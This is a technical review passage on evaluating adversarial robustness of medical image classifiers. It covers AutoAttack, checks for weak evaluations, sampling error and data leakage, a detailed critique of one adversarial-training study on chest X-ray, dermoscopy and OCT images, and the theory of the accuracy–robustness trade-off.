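DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose an OCT classifier gives its four classes the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so large scores do not make the gradient vanish as they did in the two-pixel example.

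The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries up to 5,000 random square-shaped changes per image and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it can expose gradient masking that causes the other three to fail.

In a comparison on 43 networks, changing an attack's loss lowered robust accuracy more than changing its step size. With the cross-entropy loss, the most successful fixed-step PGD attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Automatic step sizes reduced this to 54.0%, and also switching to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.5%. The full AutoAttack was run on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the difference was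 more than 10%. AutoAttack's designers recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack needs some changes for many medical tasks. Its DLR loss uses the third-highest class score, so it is undefined for a classifier with only two classes, such as pneumonia and normal, or melanoma and benign moles. Substituting the second-highest score would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, with a gradient of zero. The standard version of AutoAttack also uses a targeted form of the loss that needs at least four classes, and it tries nine target classes per image, but a four-class OCT model has only three incorrect classes. A paper that reports AutoAttack results on a two-class task should explain what it used instead.

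Carlini and colleagues warn that running even the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough, and that evaluators should adapt them to the defence. Adapting the attack matters most for defences that add something at test time, such as random noise or an image filter. An adversarially trained classifier is an ordinary network once training ends, so a standard attack tests it more fairly than it tests those defences.

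### Checks on a published table

A reader can find many weak evaluations without running any code, because some results are impossible if the attacks worked properly.

| What to expect | Reason | Likely cause if not |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy is no higher than clean accuracy | The attacker may leave the image alone | Label leaking, or an attack that corrects the network's own mistakes |
| Robust accuracy does not rise as ε grows | A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size |
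| PGD leaves a lower accuracy than FGSM | PGD can correct its direction after each step | Gradient masking, or a poor step size |
| AutoAttack leaves an accuracy only slightly below PGD's | A good PGD attack already finds most of the adversarial examples | PGD was too weak |
| White-box attacks leave a lower accuracy than black-box ones | An attacker who knows the weights can also run any black-box attack | Gradient masking |
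| With more than two classes, an attack aimed at the least likely class leaves a higher accuracy than an untargeted one | The untargeted attacker can aim for whichever error is easiest | The untargeted attack was too weak |

*Checks that need only the published figures.*

Attacks can be compared only on the same network and test images, with the same perturbation budget. PGD is expected to lower accuracy more than FGSM, but a small reversal can be due to chance. The two may also tie when the budget is very small or when both fool the network on every image.

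A failed check can have a mundane cause. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence called Sabre, against which iterative attacks had done no better than single-step ones. Sabre's designers replied that the iterative attacks would have done better if the attacks had changed only images that the network classified correctly. An attacker has no reason to alter an image that the network already gets wrong, and doing so may accidentally correct the answer. Fixing one line of code was enough to break Sabre. For the fifth check, *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) regards black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail as a strong indication of masked gradients.

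Checking whether an attack targeted the least likely class is particularly important for OCT. A two-class task has only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. In a four-class task, the least likely class is usually the hardest error to produce. Rodriguez and colleagues targeted that class, so their robust accuracies on OCT scans are probably too high. AutoAttack's targeted attacks don't have this weakness because they try several target classes and need only one to succeed.

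An attack success rate that hardly changes as ε grows is also a warning sign, unless the attack already succeeds on every image. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), white-box success against convolutional networks stayed between 93% and 94% as ε grew from 2/255 to 32/255, probably because the networks had been trained only on ImageNet, never on the medical images. They would have misclassified most images before any attack, and the study counted every misclassified image as a success. The study tested seven networks on four medical datasets, found almost no correlation between success rates and how much the images changed across 3,500 combinations of settings, and concluded that success rates alone are an inadequate measure of robustness. Reporting image quality alongside success rates is sensible, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

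A table that passes every check may still overstate robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They argue that five commonly used signs of gradient masking don't cover all cases, so the absence of all five doesn't rule it out.

### Sampling error

An accuracy also depends on which images happened to be in the test set. For an accuracy p on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

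1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 82% measured on 300 images has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 300) = 0.043, or about ±4.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 86%. Reducing the margin to ±1 point would take about 5,700 images. If only 30 of the 300 images show disease, an 82% detection rate among those 30 has a margin of about ±14 points.

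The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack fools the network on all 300 images, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but the true robust accuracy could be as high as about 1%.

A comparison of two networks on the same images can be more precise than their separate margins suggest, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 300 images, and the first network is right on 13 and the second on 7. The first leads by 2 points, with a margin of about 1.96 × √20 / 300, or ±2.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Few papers report the number of disagreements, so readers usually can't make this calculation. The margin also leaves out variation between training runs, which only repeated training can measure.

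### One patient on both sides of the split

All of these calculations assume that the test images are new to the network. If images of one patient appear in both the training set and the test set, the network can recognise the patient by a pacemaker or the shape of the ribs and repeat the label it learned, so the accuracy partly measures memorisation.

In a dataset such as ChestX-ray14, which has 3.6 images per patient on average, a random split by image almost inevitably puts images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the images go into training, the chance that a test image from a patient with four images has at least one of the other three in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Researchers can prevent this overlap by assigning all of a patient's images to the same set.

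Augmentation, which creates extra images by flipping, rotating or brightening the originals, can cause the same problem in a more extreme form. If researchers augment the images before splitting them into training and test sets, the test set contains near-copies of training images. This inflates clean accuracy and probably inflates robust accuracy even more, since adversarially trained networks tend to withstand attacks much better on training images than on new ones.

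The calculated margin of error is also too small when test images are related. Suppose a test has 300 images, four from each of 75 patients, and the classifier gets either all four of a patient's images right or all four wrong. The test is then only as informative as one with 75 unrelated images, and the margin at 82% accuracy is ±8.7 points instead of ±4.3.

### How the verdict changes on chest X-rays

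*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to 2021. Each study used only one chest X-ray dataset, and nine tested only one architecture. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, but with very few steps and limited budgets. Only two tested a strong defence.

They then ran their own tests on networks without adversarial training. Six were DenseNet-121 networks, a convolutional design in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. Five were each trained on one dataset: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC or RSNA. The sixth was trained on the first three combined. To compare architectures, they also tested a residual network trained on the combined data. Each network scored 18 findings, and each test used 5,120 images.

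Because one X-ray can show several diseases, the study used *k-robust accuracy*, the fraction of the network's k top-ranked findings under attack that are also among the k highest true labels. Random guessing would score 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3. The main attack was PGD with 25 steps and ε = 1/255, computed either on the tested network (white-box) or on one of the other five networks (transfer).

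| Training data | k = 1, white-box | k = 1, transfer | k = 3, white-box | k = 3, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8% | 15.7–15.8% | 21.4% | 21.6–21.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3–1.4% | 6.3% | 6.1–6.4% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 9.0–10.0% | 34.9% | 34.9–35.4% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 8.0–8.5% | 27.9% | 27.0–27.5% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.1–7.3% | 21.2% | 26.1–27.6% |
| First three combined | 4.8% | 2.3–2.5% | 32.1% | 36.1–36.8% |

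*k-robust accuracy on ChestX-ray14 images in the experiments of Ghamizi and colleagues.*

The networks' robustness ranking depends on the metric and the test images. The ChestX-ray14 network is the most robust for k = 1, but for k = 3 the PadChest network leads under white-box attack and the combined network leads on average. For k = 1, the ChestX-ray14 network scored 13.8% on images from its own dataset, 34.4% on CheXpert and 3.3% on PadChest. The combined DenseNet scored higher than the residual network on ChestX-ray14 images (4.8% against 3.3%) but lower on PadChest images (8.6% against 11.4%).

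The attack's goal also changed the results. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that some errors are more dangerous than others, so they designed an attack that pushes the network towards findings that rarely occur with its original diagnosis. It lowered the ChestX-ray14 network's result from 13.8% to 2.7% for k = 1, and the combined network's from 32.1% to 11.1% for k = 3. Their RISK score, which measures how far an attack moves the output towards such rare combinations, did not correlate with the usual error measures.

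These figures fail several of the checks above. For k = 1, the combined network did better against its own white-box attack (4.8%) than against transferred ones (at most 2.5%), a difference much larger than the sampling error of about 0.6 points. Robust accuracy for k = 1 also rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as ε grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, and Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that the attack used too few steps. The risk-based attack should not have beaten the untargeted one unless it had a larger budget, and they don't state whether it did.

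The untargeted attack was therefore probably too weak. In most rows of the table, the scores barely change with the network used to generate the attack. This would also happen if the attack had little effect and the scores mainly reflected clean performance. The paper doesn't report clean k-accuracy, so readers can't check this. The metric is also flawed, because true labels are only 0 or 1. If an X-ray shows one disease, the second and third places are ties between absent findings, so even a perfect classifier could score as low as one third for k = 3.

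The experiments support the claim that rankings depend on the metric. They are weak evidence that some chest X-ray networks resist attack without adversarial training, or that previous reports of 100% attack success were "far from true". The recommended practice doesn't depend on these figures. It is to state a precise and realistic threat model, specify what the attacker knows about the target's training data, match the metric to the task, consider which errors would do the most harm, and test defended networks with strong attacks and larger budgets. That list should also include reporting clean accuracy in the same metric, because otherwise a low score under attack could be due to a poor classifier.

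## What happened when chest X-ray, dermoscopy and OCT classifiers were trained this way?

Rodriguez and colleagues applied PGD-based adversarial training to all three kinds of image, using the same four network designs for each. Under attack, the networks with standard training misclassified almost every image, while the adversarially trained ones classified 47% to 82% correctly. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 to 32 percentage points. The direction of both effects is clear, but gaps and probable errors in the paper make several of the exact figures unreliable.

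### Data, networks and attack

The chest X-ray set has 5,863 greyscale images labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". The OCT set comes from the same public collection and has 84,495 greyscale scans in the usual four classes. The dermoscopy set has about 17,800 colour images labelled "melanoma" or "not melanoma". According to its Kaggle page, they are drawn from HAM10000, a public collection of skin lesion images.

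Rodriguez and colleagues trained ResNet-8, ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 on images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. They shuffled each dataset and split it into training, validation and test images ten times, then trained every network from random weights on each split. Adversarial training started from the weights that this standard training produced.

The fifth network, a plain five-layer convolutional model called CBR-LargeT, received only standard training. It had resisted attacks best when all five had been trained that way. The abstract claims that adversarial training helps networks of every complexity, but the experiment did not test it on CBR-LargeT, which the paper calls the least complex.

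The test attack was 20-step PGD, aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. It ran on about 150 test images per class, or about 300 X-rays, 300 skin images and 600 OCT scans. The paper gives the test budgets without a scale, but they are almost certainly grey levels out of 255. The pixels ran from 0 to 1, so a budget of 10 on that scale would let an attacker replace the whole image.

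| Images | Network | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss in points | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (ε = 10) | ResNet-8 | 97.43% | 94.01% | 3.4 | 82.14% |
| | ResNet-20 | 97.46% | 88.27% | 9.2 | 74.05% |
| | ResNet-32 | 97.41% | 84.92% | 12.5 | 72.96% |
| | ResNet-50 | 96.90% | 89.90% | 7.0 | 61.11% |
| Dermoscopy (ε = 1) | ResNet-8 | 95.53% | 88.14% | 7.4 | 82.37% |
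| | ResNet-20 | 95.03% | 89.56% | 5.5 | 74.49% |
| | ResNet-32 | 95.07% | 88.02% | 7.1 | 80.01% |
| | ResNet-50 | 95.20% | 89.64% | 5.6 | 74.92% |
| Retinal OCT (ε = 4) | ResNet-8 | 95.53% | 78.12% | 17.4 | 47.28% |
| | ResNet-20 | 95.03% | 71.01% | 24.0 | 62.56% |
| | ResNet-32 | 95.07% | 62.77% | 32.3 | 57.06% |
| | ResNet-50 | 95.20% | 88.67% | 6.5 | 67.95% |

*Accuracies that Rodriguez and colleagues report, with the loss in clean accuracy calculated from them. The budgets are those of the PGD test.*

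### The cost in clean accuracy

Every network lost clean accuracy on every kind of image. The loss averaged 8 points on X-rays (range 3 to 12), 6 on dermoscopy (5 to 7) and 20 on OCT (7 to 32).

The accuracy losses look larger when expressed as errors. ResNet-8 on X-rays had the smallest loss in the table, but its errors rose from 2.6 to 6.0 per 100 images. On OCT scans, ResNet-32's errors rose from 5 to 37 per 100.

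The paper reports only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell which errors became more common, which would matter to a hospital. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients in the test set, ResNet-32's 15% error rate on X-rays could mean that it missed 30% of the pneumonias and raised no false alarms, or that it missed none and raised false alarms for 30% of the healthy patients.

The largest accuracy losses on OCT were probably not necessary for robustness. Of the four networks, ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy on these scans, under 7 points, and also did best under attack. Network size alone doesn't explain the differences, because clean accuracy fell steadily from ResNet-8 to ResNet-32, then jumped by 26 points at ResNet-50. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the training runs went badly.

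To weigh the loss against the gain, one can ask how common attacks would have to be before adversarial training reduced the total number of errors. Let c be the loss in clean accuracy and r the accuracy under attack after adversarial training. If the standard-trained network gets every attacked image wrong, the break-even share of attacked images is

c / (c + r)

For ResNet-8 on X-rays, the standard-trained network makes fewer errors overall if less than 3.4 / (3.4 + 82.1), or 4%, of images are attacked. Across the four networks, this break-even rate ranges from 4% to 15% on X-rays, 7% to 8% on dermoscopy and 9% to 36% on OCT. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't, and a fraudster would choose the images where an error pays most.

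### The stated gains, and why they can't be compared

Rodriguez and colleagues state that adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD attack by more than 60 points on X-rays (ε = 10), 73 on dermoscopy (ε = 1) and 46 on OCT (ε = 4).

These figures are apparently minimums across the four networks. The least robust X-ray network scored 61.11% after adversarial training, so a gain of more than 60 points means it scored below 1.11% with standard training. By the same subtraction, the least robust dermoscopy network scored below 1.5% with standard training, and the least robust OCT network below 1.3%. The best networks may have gained up to 82 points on X-rays, 82 on dermoscopy and 68 on OCT.

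ResNet-8 scored 82% under attack on both X-rays and skin images, but the X-ray attack had a perturbation budget (ε) ten times as large. Accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to ε, so readers can't convert the results to a common budget or conclude from them that adversarial training worked best on dermoscopy.

The size of the gain also depends on which budget a researcher reports. With a tiny budget, the standard-trained network still gets most images right, so there is little to gain, and with a huge one, both networks fail. The gain peaks in between, at a different ε for each dataset. The paper doesn't explain why it reports these three budgets. Its table of standard-trained networks reports budgets chosen to separate the most and least robust networks by the widest margin, and a similar choice here would make the gains look as large as possible.

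The number of classes also affects how these accuracies compare. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, and it scores 50% on two equally common classes and 25% on four. ResNet-50's 61% on attacked X-rays is therefore only 11 points above that classifier's score, while its 68% on attacked OCT scans is 43 points above.

### Identical baselines for dermoscopy and OCT

In all four cases, the standard-trained ResNet's average clean accuracy is the same on dermoscopy and OCT to two decimals. The standard deviations over the ten runs differ (for ResNet-50, 0.85 points on dermoscopy and 2.71 on OCT), and so do CBR-LargeT's average clean accuracies on dermoscopy and OCT.

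Someone probably copied four averages into the wrong row. Even if a network's true accuracy were the same on both datasets, the averages of ten runs would typically differ by several tenths of a point. The chance of an exact match is around 1% for one network and less than one in ten million for all four.

The last digits suggest which row is wrong. Ten runs on 300 images give 3,000 predictions, so an average accuracy on a two-class task must be a multiple of 1/30 of a percentage point, and its second decimal can only be 0, 3 or 7. All 15 dermoscopy figures for standard-trained networks, with and without attack, fit this pattern, as do 13 of the 15 X-ray figures. Ten runs on 600 OCT scans halve the step, so the second decimal can also be 2, 5 or 8. Seven of the other 11 OCT figures end in 5 or 8.

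The four averages shared by the dermoscopy and OCT rows end in 3, 3, 7 and 0. Dermoscopy results would have to end that way, but four genuine OCT results would do so only about one time in 16. The OCT row is therefore more likely to be the copy, so the accuracy loss on OCT is the uncertain one.

The true OCT baselines are probably in the mid-nineties, because CBR-LargeT scored 96.30%, a figure that doesn't match its dermoscopy result, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe all five networks as performing similarly on unaltered images. Even with a baseline of 90%, the three smaller networks would lose 12, 19 and 27 points. ResNet-50's loss would shrink from 6.5 points to 1.3, so its apparently small loss is the least certain figure in the table.

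### Were two of the budgets swapped?

The dermoscopy networks were trained and tested at the same budget, 1/255. For X-rays, the paper lists a training budget of 3/255 and a test budget of 10/255, while for OCT it lists 10/255 and 4/255. These two pairs look odd, because swapping either the training budgets or the test budgets between them would bring training and testing much closer together.

| Reading | Chest X-ray: training ε, test ε | Retinal OCT: training ε, test ε |
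|---|---|---|
| As printed | 3, 10 | 10, 4 |
| Training budgets swapped | 10, 10 | 3, 4 |
| Test budgets swapped | 3, 4 | 10, 10 |

*Three ways to read the budgets, in grey levels out of 255.*

According to the printed values, the X-ray networks were attacked with more than three times their training budget, a budget the training attack may not even have reached. ResNet-8's accuracy was still only 12 points lower under this attack than on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues had found that accuracy on handwritten digits fell sharply just past the training budget. X-rays might behave differently, but the result would be remarkable, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

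Swapping the training budgets would remove that surprise, but the OCT networks would then have lost up to 32 points of clean accuracy from training at 3/255, while the X-ray networks would have lost at most 12 from training at 10/255. That would also be surprising, because a larger budget usually lowers clean accuracy more, though this needn't hold across different datasets.

The results fit best if the test budgets are swapped. The OCT networks would then have had both the largest training budget and the largest losses. The swap would also help explain the results for the standard-trained ResNet-8. It still classified 56% of OCT scans correctly under PGD at ε = 2, but the stated gain implies that it scored under 1.3% at the OCT test budget, which is easier to believe if that budget was ε = 10 rather than ε = 4.

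One good reason to doubt this reading is that the test budgets appear in the same order in both the text and the results table, while the training budgets appear only once. A slip in one sentence is more likely than the same slip in two places, unless one was copied from the other. The question can't be settled from the paper alone, so the 82% that ResNet-8 achieved on attacked X-rays could refer to changes of 10 grey levels or of 4.

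### Unknown spread and an unknown sample

Rodriguez and colleagues report an average and standard deviation over ten runs for the standard-trained networks, but only single numbers for the adversarially trained ones, without saying how many runs these summarise. Results under attack can vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 16 points for the standard-trained ResNets under PGD on dermoscopy. Adversarially trained networks may well vary less, but this can't be checked from the paper.

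The size of the test sample is also unclear. In a single test on 300 images, every accuracy is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, so its decimals must be .00, .33 or .67. None of the 16 adversarial-training figures for X-rays and dermoscopy has these decimals. If the figures were averages over ten such tests, they would all end in 0, 3 or 7, as the standard-training figures do. Only three of them end that way, which is about as many as would by chance.

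The adversarially trained networks were therefore probably tested on a different number of images than the standard-trained ones, though the paper doesn't mention a second sample. The two clean accuracies for each network may come from different images, which adds some noise to every accuracy loss in the table. If the sample had about 300 images, sampling error alone would be about ±4 points for an accuracy of 82%.

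Most of the rankings are doubtful. On dermoscopy, ResNet-8 led ResNet-32 under attack by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. On X-rays, ResNet-8 led ResNet-50 by 21 points, which is too large a gap for sampling error, but one unlucky training run could still have produced it.

Rodriguez and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the adversarially trained network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust, and that if clean accuracies are similar, the least complex network probably will be. The network with the highest clean accuracy was the most robust on X-rays (ResNet-8) and OCT (ResNet-50), but the network with the second-highest was the least robust on both (ResNet-50 on X-rays and ResNet-8 on OCT). On dermoscopy, the two networks with the highest clean accuracy were the two least robust.

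With four networks, the same one would rank first on both measures by chance a quarter of the time. At least two such matches in three datasets would happen by chance about 16% of the time, so the rule could be a coincidence. The second part of the rule, about the least complex network, is based only on the dermoscopy results.

### The choice of target class

Testing an OCT network with attacks aimed at the least likely class can overstate its robustness. Suppose a network gives a healthy scan a score of 4 for normal, 3 for drusen, 0 for diabetic macular oedema and −1 for choroidal neovascularisation, and the limit on perturbation size lets an attack change the gap between any two scores by at most 3. An attack aimed at drusen succeeds because it has to close a gap of only 1, but an attack aimed at neovascularisation has to close a gap of 5 and fails, unless it happens to give drusen the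 highest score. The scan then counts as robust even though an allowed change would have altered the diagnosis.

The true worst-case accuracies on OCT could therefore be well below the reported 47% to 68%. The comparison with standard training is more reliable than these figures, since both kinds of network were tested with the same targeted attack.

The attacks used in training may have had the same weakness. If they also aimed at the least likely class, the OCT networks trained mainly against the errors that are hardest to cause. The printed training objective leaves this unclear because it has the attacker's target label where the true label belongs. That must be a mistake, since it would train the network to give the attacker's answer, and networks with 94% clean accuracy had clearly learned the true labels.

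On the two-class tasks, the choice of target class matters only for images that the network already misclassifies. For those images, the class that the network rates least likely is the correct one, so an attack that targets it corrects the mistake. This could inflate accuracy under attack by as much as the network's error rate on clean images, which after adversarial training was 6 to 15% on X-rays and 10 to 12% on dermoscopy.

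The results for standard-trained networks suggest that the attack didn't correct their errors. ResNet-50 misclassified 3.1% of unaltered X-rays, so a strong attack that corrected those errors would have left it with an accuracy of about 3%, but the stated gain implies an accuracy of less than 1.2%. Rodriguez and colleagues presumably aimed at the wrong class whatever the network had answered. Even if they hadn't, subtracting every error the attack could have corrected would still leave the adversarially trained networks with an accuracy of at least 51% on attacked X-rays and 64% on attacked skin images.

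### Copies in the dermoscopy set

The dermoscopy set has 17,800 images, but *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes only 10,015 in the collection it comes from. If all 17,800 come from that collection, at least about 7,800 must be copies or altered versions of others.

The set that Rodriguez and colleagues downloaded had probably been balanced already, with about eight versions of each melanoma and one of every other lesion. *A Novel Multi-Task Learning Network Based on Melanoma Segmentation and Classification*, a separate study of the same collection, counts 1,113 melanomas and 8,902 other lesions. It used rotation, flips and changes of contrast and brightness to even out the two classes. Doubling 8,902 gives 17,804, which is almost exactly the 17,800 in the downloaded set. This is an inference from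 the totals, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

If so, the random splits left altered copies of almost every test melanoma in the training set, and a network could match the lesion to those copies instead of learning to diagnose melanoma. If only the melanomas were augmented, any trace of the process, such as slight blurring from rotation, would also reveal the label, so the network might not even need to recognise the lesion.

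The X-ray and OCT results may have a milder form of the problem. The paper describes its splits only as random shuffles and doesn't mention keeping each patient's images together. An OCT examination usually produces many neighbouring slices of the same eye, so the 84,495 scans almost certainly include many near-duplicates.

Such overlap raises clean accuracy after both standard and adversarial training, so it partly cancels out in the difference between them. Under attack, the standard-trained networks score close to zero with or without overlap, so the gain includes the full inflation of the adversarially trained networks' scores.

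The label "not melanoma" could also mislead a dermatologist, because it does not rule out cancer. HAM10000 contains basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, and a classifier that labels it "not melanoma" is scored as correct.

### What the pictures add

Rodriguez and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the output, to look for signs of what adversarial training changes inside a network. After standard training, CBR-LargeT's maps concentrated on the diseased region, while ResNet-50's were scattered. The researchers thought this partly explained why CBR-LargeT was more robust.

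After adversarial training, ResNet-50's maps became concentrated and ResNet-8's became scattered, but ResNet-8 was more robust on both X-rays and dermoscopy. A concentrated map is therefore not a reliable sign of robustness, at least when comparing different networks. Adversarial training did move ResNet-50's attention from the background to the anatomy, which could still matter to a doctor who has to check the classifier's reasoning.

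Their pictures of decision boundaries have the same problem. They reduced each network's final outputs to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together, and coloured the plane by predicted class. They blamed ResNet-50's weakness among standard-trained networks on a more complicated boundary. But adversarial training made the boundaries even more complicated while making the networks far more robust. They acknowledge that the flattening loses information, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances well, so the distance from a point to the boundary in such a picture is a poor measure of how many grey levels an attack needs.

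### Which conclusions survive

The improvement under attack holds despite all of these problems. All twelve adversarially trained networks did far better than their standard-trained versions against the same attack, and neither a swapped budget nor a miscopied baseline could create a gap of more than 46 points. Overlap between training and test images could account for part of the gap, but it appeared on all three datasets, and only the dermoscopy set shows signs of augmented copies.

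The fall in clean accuracy also holds up, although its size is less certain. The smallest loss, 3.4 points for ResNet-8 on X-rays, is more than three times the standard deviation between that network's standard runs. The dermoscopy losses are calculated correctly, but from questionable images. The OCT baseline is questionable, and one network's loss of 32 points probably owes as much to poor training as to the method. The X-ray range of 3 to 12 points is the best supported of the three, but it is unclear whether those networks were trained with perturbations of 3 grey levels or 10.

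## Why does accuracy on unaltered images fall, and what is gained in exchange?

A network with standard training uses any pattern that helps to predict the label, including nonrobust features, which are faint patterns that a change of a few grey levels can reverse. Adversarial training penalises reliance on these features, so the network loses whatever accuracy they provided. This is the main explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. Another, which may also be true, is that robust classifiers need more training images than current datasets contain. In exchange, adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better, often classify blurred or noisy images more accurately, and have gradients that are easier to interpret.

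### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p (for example 0.95) and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

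Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the reliable feature, which would have to change by more than 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

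No cleverer combination of the features escapes this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. The reason is that an attacked example whose reliable feature is right looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. Suppose a classifier follows the reliable feature in a share q of these conflicts. It then gets 5% × q of the unaltered examples wrong and 95% × q of the attacked ones right, which is 19 times as many. A clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19%.

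Adversarial training resolves the conflict in favour of the reliable feature. In a linear model, it helps to use a feature only if its average agreement with the label is roughly ε or more. Here that agreement is 0.9 for the reliable feature and 0.03 for each weak one, so a budget of 0.06 rules out all the weak features. A larger budget rules out more features, which would explain why the loss of clean accuracy grew with ε when Tsipras and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 photographs:

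| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | At most 1% |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

*CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues, with the same budget in training and testing.*

They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier.

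One of the figures from that experiment can't be right. The adversarially trained classifier reportedly scored 70.05% on unaltered test images and 74.65% under attack, but accuracy under attack can't be the higher of the two, because an attacker can always leave an image alone. The classifier scored 94.05% on unaltered training images, so the 70.05% is probably a misprint. The size of the accuracy loss on unaltered images is therefore unknown for this experiment.

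### Evidence that real images contain nonrobust features

The simple task shows that a conflict can exist, not that it exists in photographs or X-rays. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for nonrobust features in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

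E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed change:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful nonrobust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To find out whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with deliberately wrong labels:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
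2. For each training image, pick a class at random and compute a small perturbation that makes the network predict that class.
3. Label the altered image with that class. A photograph of a dog may now have the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images and 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original images. The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their new labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

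A perturbation might also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment makes leakage an unlikely explanation. It gives all images of one class the same wrong label, for example labeling every dog a cat. A network that learned what dogs look like would then misclassify unaltered dogs. The networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

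Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse and built images that mainly kept the features used by an adversarially trained network. They made each one by adjusting the pixels of an unrelated image until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original training image. Standard training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the patterns in the data as well as on the training method.

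*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) criticises Ilyas and colleagues' account for treating vulnerability purely as a matter of data. They accept that other causes exist, and mention adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful. Their experiments don't measure how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses by suppressing nonrobust features.

### A shortage of training images

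*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models each class as a cloud of normally distributed points in d dimensions. In this model, a single training example can be enough for a clean accuracy of 99%. Reaching the same robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, whatever the training algorithm.

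A classifier needs the extra examples because training on few images leaves a small random error in each of its weights. These errors mostly cancel out on an unaltered image, but an attacker can make them all add up. Averaging over more training images shrinks the errors until the attacker has too little to exploit. The factor √d is 32 for a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image and 224 for a 224 by 224 one. These numbers don't predict how many X-rays a hospital would need, because the formula leaves out unknown constants and neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent.

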